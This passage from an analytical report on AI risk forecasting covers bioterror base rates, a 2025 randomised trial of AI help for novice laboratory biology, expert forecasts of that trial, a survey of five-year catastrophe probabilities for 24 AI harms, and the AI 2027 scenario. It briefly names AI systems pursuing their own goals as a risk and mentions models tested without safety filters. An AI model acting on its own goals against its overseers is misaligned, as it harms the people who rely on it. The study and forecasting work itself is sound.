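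### When intent changes and capability doesn't

The 33,000 science graduates in the worked example could make a virus and avoid being stopped. Suppose AI never changes that number. The chance of an attack still depends on how many of them would try:

| Share who would try in a year | Chance of an attack each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per million | 0.003% | 30,000 years |
| 0.003 per million | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
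| 0.03 per million | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.3 per million | 1% | 100 years |

The last three rows cover the bottom, middle and top of Righetti's range for science graduates. The first row is the figure from his appendix, a one-in-a-billion chance that a given person would seriously try in a given year. That is 30 times lower than the figure in his main chapter, and he doesn't reconcile the two. Readers who agree on everything an AI system can do could still disagree about the risk by a factor of 30 if they used different parts of his report.

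His simulations show the same effect on deaths. The baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10% leaves the total below 10,000, and raising only the share who intend to attack to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000, because each additional person who wants to attack is also more likely to be able to.

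Estimating capability and intent separately and then multiplying the averages can be misleading, because the people most able to make a virus may also be the most likely to think of it. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, was an anthrax researcher. The model allows for this link by giving PhDs a higher rate of intent, but within each group it treats skill and intent as unrelated.

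### Does novelty make past attacks irrelevant?

One objection is that past attacks are a poor guide to the effects of a new technology. The most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is too difficult, and AI might remove that difficulty. If it does, an estimate based on attacks from before AI would be too low. Terrorists have also surprised forecasters. Nobody had used several hijacked airliners as weapons until September 2001, and al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the plan because of its scale and complexity.

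One reply is that base rates are only a starting point, to be adjusted with evidence about AI. Righetti's model allows this by estimating each parameter separately. Past attacks mainly inform his estimates of who would try and who would be stopped, while a laboratory trial can measure the change in who is able. A forecaster who learns that AI has raised the success rate from 1% to 11% can change that number and keep the others. The alternative is to start from how frightening the new capability seems. Lugar's most confident experts gave probabilities near 100% to attacks that didn't happen. If they had started from a base rate, they would at least have had to explain why the next ten years would be so different from the last thirty.

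This works well as long as AI changes only what people can do. But past attempts may be rare either because hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, or because more people want to but don't try because they expect to fail. If the second explanation is true, attempts would become more common as causing an epidemic became easier. He allowed for this by doubling his estimate of intent, but he had little evidence for choosing two rather than ten. With the rounded figures, a tenfold increase in intent among science graduates and others would bring the annual risk of an epidemic to nearly 5%, instead of about 1%. This is within his 90% range, though well above his central estimate.

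There is some evidence for the first explanation. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get more easily with bombs and guns. An infectious disease would also kill their own supporters. COVID-19 showed what a new virus can do, yet it doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. Someone acting alone, though, has fewer allies to lose than an organisation does. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so one successful attack could inspire others and make the past rate a poor guide to the future.

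The objection therefore applies most strongly to the estimate of intent, where a laboratory trial can't help. Better evidence would have to come from attempts that failed or were stopped early, which police forces don't have to publish. Righetti thinks government agencies could reduce the uncertainty with their private records. They could start by counting how many people take a practical step towards a biological weapon each year and checking whether that number has risen since capable AI systems became widely available.

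## Forecasting a laboratory trial before its results

Laboratory skill is easier to measure than intent. Righetti had to rely largely on judgement to estimate how many novices could make a virus, and he later helped run an experiment on the question. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them.

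A forecast like this gets an answer within months, whereas a forecast of a rare attack can go untested for decades.

### What the trial measured

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use AI and the internet, and 76 to one that could use only the internet. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

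Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA together, and use cells to produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

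Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse.

The trial also isn't good evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the internet group's success rate, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

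The researchers had expected far more successes, and sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The forecast was well informed, since they had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but it was almost eight times the actual rate for the AI group.

The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones outside the core. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

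There were other signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% kept cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to last.

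The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. The trial also tested beginners, whereas trained biologists might get more from AI because they can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer.

### Forecasters expected AI to help more

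*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks. The last column divides the figure with AI by the figure without it.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
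| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% | – |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

For the biosecurity experts, Parry and colleagues report only that the medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The 12% forecast for the internet group was reasonable. If the true success rate had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. The forecasts for the AI group were much further off. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about one in 280.

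The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, so it doesn't establish that superforecasters know more about laboratories than virologists do. The clearest gap was between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's, with a p-value of 0.065. A gap at least that large would turn up about 6.5% of the time if the groups didn't really differ, and the usual cutoff is 5%. For superforecasters against all the experts, the p-values were 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without it. Parry and colleagues resampled their data many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if it may have changed in nearly a quarter of them.

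Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But as the last column of the table shows, their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, close to the trial's later estimate of 1.4 for a typical task. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians isn't any one person's forecast, and the trial was too small to tell 1.3 from 2. Still, the superforecasters' advantage was in predicting how often beginners would succeed rather than how much AI would help them.

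Hong and colleagues point to evidence from social science that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of experiments. Someone predicting the next trial could therefore make their usual estimate and then move it somewhat towards no effect.

### The test scores came years early

The same institute had recently found experts making the opposite mistake. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that WISH Pittsburgh reposted. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about practical laboratory work.

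Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 could already do so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, adds that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

One panel's forecast for the virology test was more than five years too late, and another panel expected five times as many AI-assisted novices to succeed in the trial as did. The first result alone would suggest that experts underestimate AI, and the second alone that they overestimate it, but neither lesson applies to the other question. A forecaster who raised every estimate because of the virology test would have done even worse on the trial.

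The surprise about the test may have contributed to the later error. o3's score was public by the time the institute surveyed its second panel, and it is easy to picture a model that outscores virologists helping a student in a laboratory. This is a guess, which the institute could have tested only by hiding the score from some of its forecasters.

Experts in the first study may have given test scores too much weight. Their median probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test, but only to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The difference between 1.5% and 1.25% could easily be noise, but the second figure ought to be a good deal higher than the first, because it assumes that many ordinary people have a dangerous skill, while a test result may not lead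 to such a skill.

The experts also thought precautions could undo most of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from getting around their safeguards and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

### Why AI helped so much more on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, a second group published a study in which AI helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with only the internet got about 5% right, and people who also had AI got over 17%.

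Both the paper and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). People with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as people without it.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Beginners with AI in the laboratory trial had models of the same generation, but they completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without AI.

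Both results can be true because a novice can get the mark on a test question by copying a correct answer from the screen, but still has to carry out correct instructions in the laboratory. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they're healthy both take practice. Participants in both groups of the trial said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone demonstrate the work.

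The models also often suggested the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A virologist might have caught these errors. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

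A long job can also hide an improvement in one part of it. Suppose that 60% of novices can keep cells alive, 20% of those can also join the DNA, and half of those can go on to produce the virus. Then 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 6% finish. If AI raises the first figure to 75% and leaves the others alone, 7.5% finish. The help with the cells is real, but a trial with 153 people has almost no chance of detecting its effect on the final result. (The percentages are invented, though cell culture was the easiest of the three core tasks in the trial, and far fewer people managed the other two.)

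In both studies people got less out of the models than they could have. On most of the computer problems for which Zhang and colleagues had figures, the best model alone beat the novices using AI. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But those who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture, so encouraging people to use it more might not have changed much.

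The computer study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, each working both with and without AI, and the other 47 did the longer programming problems. Everyone knew which condition they were in. AI gave no advantage on one set of problems, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the most important scientific paper on the subject. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this exception is hard to interpret.

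Participants were also badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI scored about 45% and those without it scored about 35%. AI improved calibration, but someone relying on those answers in a laboratory could still waste weeks on a mistake they felt certain about.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory about this risk with evidence. The studies make it unlikely that mid-2025 models helped beginners as much at the bench as on a computer. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it would probably have detected a quadrupling. It leaves open whether the models raised the odds by half or not at all.

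### How the forecasters changed their minds

The institute also asked its 77 forecasters about the risk that had prompted the trial. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These 15 had started out only slightly less worried than the rest, so people who predicted the trial well don't seem to have a very different view of the danger.

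A small change in the outbreak forecasts was reasonable. Most respondents thought that success at the core tasks was closely related to the ability to make an influenza virus, and they cut their estimates of that ability by much more. But an outbreak also depends on accidents, people's intentions, and whether the virus spreads, none of which the trial tested.

The second-round estimates were also much closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that the evidence built a consensus. But by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the survey can't show whether they were learning from the trial or copying the group.

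The institute then asked them to imagine that someone repeats the trial in 2026 with newer models, and asked how they would judge the outbreak risk after different results. In the second row, 5% of the internet group still succeed.

| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median probability of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, respondents would therefore slightly more than double their estimate of the risk. Two people who disagree about AI and epidemics can use a table like this to find out whether they expect different results from the next trial, or expect the same result but disagree about how much it matters.

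### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

After an experiment, people can easily explain why the result supports what they already thought. Someone who was worried about AI before Active Site's trial can point out that the models were old and the participants hadn't learnt to use them properly. A person who wasn't worried can reply that AI failed the only realistic test. Both would have had an explanation ready for the opposite result. Writing down beforehand how they would respond to each possible result makes it harder for them to explain the result away.

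It also allows a check on the numbers. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a forecaster adopts the figures in the table, and gives a 90% chance to the first result, 9% to the second and 1% to the third. Their estimate today should be

0.90 × 0.3% + 0.09 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 1.3% = 0.35%.

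If they currently say 1%, either that figure or something in the table is wrong. So nobody can consistently expect an experiment to reassure them. Anyone whose estimate would rise after a bad result must lower it after a good one.

People may not follow through on what they wrote. The experts in the 2025 study put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists, and AI did so within months. Yet the institute's later panel gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event, as if AI had not reached that level. The panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone broke a commitment. The later forecasters may have had good reason to think a test score matters less than the first panel supposed. But if the institute had asked the first panel again after April 2025, it would have learnt whether the 1.5% was a considered judgement or a reaction to an alarming question.

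A plan for updating can also fail because the experiment turns out to be weaker than expected. Active Site designed its trial to have a 90% chance of detecting roughly a tripling of the odds. Suppose someone thought beforehand that a tripling and no effect were equally likely, and planned to update only on whether the difference was statistically significant. A non-significant result has about a 95% chance if AI has no effect, and would have had a 10% chance if it tripled the odds. The probability of a tripling would then drop from 50% to

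0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) = 0.10.

Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial really had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so a non-significant result had a 27% chance of happening anyway. The right answer is then

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95) = 0.22.

For a doubling of the odds, the same calculation gives 40%, hardly less than the 50% the forecaster started with. Only nine people completed the core tasks. The forecaster could have allowed for such a small number by adding a line to the plan, such as "if fewer than 20 people complete the core tasks, I will treat the result as weak evidence about small effects".

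The institute's respondents expect 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with half answering between 6% and 7.5%, even though their previous median forecast was 22 points too high.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, still relies on the mid-2025 trial. It also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments. Participants in the mid-2025 trial got many wrong sequences from their models, so newer models might remove one of the obstacles that stopped them. Forecasters who expected almost no change by 2026 may have given this possibility too little weight, as the first panel did with the virology test.

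A repeat of the same size would probably be too small to show whether the forecasters were right. If the true success rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce between two and ten successes among 77 people (3% to 13%), a range that also includes the forecast for 2030. The organisers could recruit several times as many people, or give them longer than eight weeks. They could also ask forecasters to predict how many participants will reach each step of each task, since far more people get partway than finish.

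## Experts' five-year probabilities for 24 kinds of AI harm

Most forecasts of AI disasters, unlike those of the laboratory trial, take years to resolve, and governments and companies have to make decisions before then. They can still check whether a probability makes sense by comparing it with related probabilities, history and the exact wording of the question.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

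### A hundred points and five levels of harm

Panelists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The researchers invited some, colleagues nominated others, and some put themselves forward. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

In this Delphi study, participants first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. A total of 214 people completed the three rounds.

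For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The scale described ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, democracy and privacy. These are its entries for two of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
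| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Panellists did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The next table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

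| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues kept the second scenario vague on purpose, and they acknowledge that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

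### From five years to one

Probabilities for different periods can't be compared directly. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, then avoiding one for five years means avoiding it five times in a row. A 10% chance over five years therefore works out at

1 − 0.90^(1/5) = 0.021, or 2.1% a year.

Dividing a five-year risk of 10% by five gives 2% a year, close enough to the correct 2.1%, but the shortcut fails for larger numbers. A 90% chance over five years is 37% a year, while dividing by five gives 18%. A risk of 2.1% a year compounds to 34% over twenty years.

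The same conversion turns Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year for an epidemic started by a small group into about 0.75% over five years. That is still far below the panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, a much broader category. Comparing the annual 0.15% directly with the five-year 21% would overstate the ratio fivefold.

The yearly risk may not be constant, since AI systems are improving. Yearly risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% also add up to about 10% over five years. A forecaster who expects this rising pattern agrees with the constant-risk forecaster about the total risk by 2030, but thinks the first year is only a quarter as dangerous. After a first year without a catastrophe, the constant-risk forecaster should put the risk over the remaining four years at 8.1%, and the other should put it at 9.7%. These calculations are based on the study's figures, but the panellists gave no yearly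 probabilities, so nobody knows which pattern they had in mind.

### Adding up the list

Eighteen risks of 10% each might seem to make a catastrophe of some kind almost certain. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.90¹⁸ = 0.85.

If the 18 outcomes were completely dependent, so that all happened or none did, the chance would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for this combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

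The warning is a good reason to reject the 85%. But several of the 18 figures are well above 10%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. So even with complete dependence, the panel's averages imply a chance of at least 21.5%, which most people would call high.

The categories overlap, so a single disaster could count under four or five of them. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Governance failure and competition between developers are more causes of other harms than separate harms, which is why one panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe.

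The experts put the risk of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 kinds of harm. Those estimates imply that, on average, at least 18 × 0.10 = 1.8 kinds would cause one, whether or not the risks are independent. For example, if each risk were exactly 10% and all 18 catastrophes happened together or not at all, there would be a 10% chance of 18 and a 90% chance of none, which still averages 1.8. Anyone who finds that average absurd has to reject some of the 18 probabilities.

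Because different experts rated different risks, these sums may not describe what any one person believes. The researchers could have checked by also asking each panellist for the chance of at least one catastrophe under any of the headings. Someone who answered 10% after giving a single risk 20% would have noticed the contradiction.

### How often $100 billion losses happen

Large losses are common enough to provide a base rate. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the financial crisis of 2008, Japan's earthquake and tsunami in 2011, COVID-19 from 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 each cost more than $100 billion. Each five-year block from 2001 to 2025 had at least one such loss. COVID-19 is the only new cause in those 25 years that clearly killed more than a million people.

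Based on this record, a forecaster would expect a $100 billion loss from some cause in almost any five years, and a new cause of a million deaths in perhaps one five-year period out of five. The second figure is very rough because it rests on a single case. Still, a 10% chance of a million deaths from one kind of AI harm would be half the rate for all new causes combined, while a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss is much less remarkable.

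The two thresholds also differ greatly in seriousness. Treating them as equal values each death at $100,000, while American regulators commonly value preventing one at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $10 trillion. People who hear of a 10% chance of "catastrophe" will probably picture the deaths, which are more vivid, although the panellists may have been thinking mainly of the money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that panellists may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

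The researchers did make one check against present losses. In a pilot test with six experts, they set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. Some risks already cost more than that each year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion.

The scale also doesn't specify whether the loss has to come from one event or can build up over five years. Some panellists let it build up. Anonymous comments on three of the risks use a threshold of $20 billion a year, which isn't on the scale but is $100 billion divided by five. According to two of these comments, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI scams have already passed it. Another panellist pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe, even if society was flourishing.

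On this reading, a catastrophe can be quite ordinary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true figure is $300 billion, AI would need to account for only a fifteenth of it to reach $100 billion in five years. The infrastructure scale has a similar problem. Its example of a catastrophe is "multiple countries without power", which, taken literally, describes the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 that lasted less than a day in most places.

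### What an average of 10% can hide

When people read a question in different ways, the average of their answers may match nobody's opinion. Suppose 18 of 20 panellists imagine a sudden disaster and give it 1%, while the other two add up losses that are already happening and give 90%. The average is 9.9%, but the median is 1%. The study's headline figures are averages. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophe. They published their data, so other researchers can calculate the medians.

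The five levels may have pushed the answers up too. Someone who knew nothing about a risk and divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages in the table. The experiments on fault trees showed that people give more weight to a cause when a diagram splits it into two branches, and splitting outcomes into levels could have a similar effect. The researchers could test this by giving another panel a scale with three levels below catastrophe, or six. If the probability of catastrophe changed much, the answers would partly reflect the design of the form.

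Panellists also tend to think in round numbers. One noticed that the two scenarios had changed their own answer by about five percentage points, and wondered how much of the change was bias. Someone who adjusts estimates five points at a time can't express a probability of 0.5%, so a finding that all 24 risks stay above 5% is weaker than it looks.

Saeri and colleagues compared their results with forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would treat 10% and 1% as consistent. Forecasters in tournaments have given much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. The researchers also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually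 worried about it.

### Breaking a risk into parts

A panellist who gives weapons and cyberattacks 21% doesn't have to explain whether the danger comes from ransomware, drones or a virus. Two papers from December 2025, mostly by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, take the opposite approach and build up an estimate from its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

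1. Choose scenarios that represent a larger area of risk, by combining kinds of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a measurable sign of what AI can do, such as its score on a cybersecurity test.
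5. Ask experts how each of the four numbers would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the experts' ranges in a simulation like Righetti's, which gives a range for the total damage.

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds and does $2 million of damage, so the yearly total is

200 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $200 million.

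Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 250, the attempts to 12, the success rate to 6% and the damage to $2.2 million. None of these numbers rises by more than a quarter, yet the total almost doubles, to $396 million. An expert who estimates the total directly could easily miss this. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates all four numbers by 50% will get a total about five times the correct one.

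The second paper applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, the estimated damage was higher when attackers used the best AI systems available at the time. Each of the four numbers contributed to the increase in at least one scenario, but no single number was the main cause in every scenario.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. To cover more scenarios cheaply, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts. Where the researchers could compare the two, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones. But the models gave lower estimates of how much AI would raise the quantities, and their ranges were narrower, especially for very capable AI.

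Agreement between the models and the humans doesn't show that either is right, because language models learn from what people have written and may repeat the same mistakes. The models' narrower ranges are also a concern. There is least evidence about the most capable systems, so a careful forecaster would give wider ranges for them. One human expert reviewed the models' estimates for implausible values, which can catch absurd numbers but can't replace comparing the estimates with real losses.

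Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data for such a comparison. They don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, so it couldn't replace the panel's judgement on inequality or the concentration of power. For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyberattack models.

The older methods they draw on come from industries such as nuclear power. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that those methods assume engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. The paper also finds no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods.

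Adding up estimates for a list of scenarios leaves out any scenario not on the list. People who estimate the total directly can allow for routes to harm they can't name, though the fault-tree experiments suggest they won't allow enough. It makes sense to do both and compare the results. If the scenarios add up to $2 billion a year and the direct estimate is $20 billion, either the list is missing something important or the direct estimate is too high. Nobody appears to have tested which approach forecasts AI harm more accurately.

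### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They said a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, but nobody has either for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and a good record on everyday questions doesn't show that they can judge events that have never happened. Expressing their guesses as probabilities makes them seem more rigorous than they are.

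Their argument applies to some of the panel's 24 risks more than others. Experts can at least start from a long record of losses when they estimate the risk of cybercrime, but they have no such record for AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks of that kind.

The publicity for the study supports the worry about false authority. According to a footnote in the paper, the figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. But a heading in MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out this caveat and states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". Both the paper and the summary add that a risk of this size would count as "intolerable" under established rules for managing risk. The paper's examples are guidelines for American dams, and engineers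 have long records of dam failures to work from.

Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that people who refuse to give numbers make the same judgements in words. An official who calls a risk "too speculative" to spend money on has decided that its probability is low, without saying how low. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, its makers know they have to revise it. Numbers also show experts exactly where they disagree.

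This is a good reason to write numbers down, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate enough to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the research organisation RAND on when AI will match people at most paid work. Language models mostly drafted it under human direction. The field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration, so as a compromise Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to construct scenarios and to prepare for those that are plausible and serious, as military planners do. But planners can't prepare for every plausible scenario, and choosing among them requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

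A rough probability is often enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by a fifth pays for itself, on average, if that chance is above 5%, because 0.05 × 0.20 × $100 billion = $1 billion. Someone who accepts the panel's 10% should buy it, and a sceptic who thinks the true figure is 1% should not, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can verify. An equally effective safeguard that costs $50 million pays for itself at any chance above 0.25%, so both of them can buy it without agreeing on the probability.

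## AI 2027: a dated scenario graded by its authors

Nobody can fully check the panel's five-year probabilities until the end of 2030. Some forecasters instead write a story with a date for each event, so readers can check it along the way. The best-known example is AI 2027, which a small team released in April 2025. It describes AI overtaking human experts during 2027. In early 2026 the team estimated that AI had been advancing about 65% as fast as in the story.

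### The 2021 essay

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), had already tried this in *What 2026 looks like*, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He described each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed all of it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on. He had to make up many details, and kept some that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

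Much of it came true. He expected people to pay for chatbots because they were fun, and AI companies to earn back their training costs within a year or so. By 2025, he wrote, developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer before answering. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026. Some events came sooner than he expected. He put the fight between the United States and China over computer chips in 2024, but the American export restrictions began in late 2022.

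He wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and excitement about AI to fade. He was most wrong about propaganda. In the essay, AI-written campaigns push much of the political content on social media by 2024. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and American Christians have built a separate set of email, payment and social media services.

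In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who said he had got this prediction basically wrong. He still thought the technology could do what he had described. He used to say that governments and political parties had been slower to use it than he feared, but he was no longer sure. Technology companies had also stopped openly taking sides against the right, which removed the reason he had given for a split. These are mistakes about intent and adoption, like those OpenAI made about GPT-2. But he thought AI propaganda might still be as influential as he had predicted without anyone realising, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

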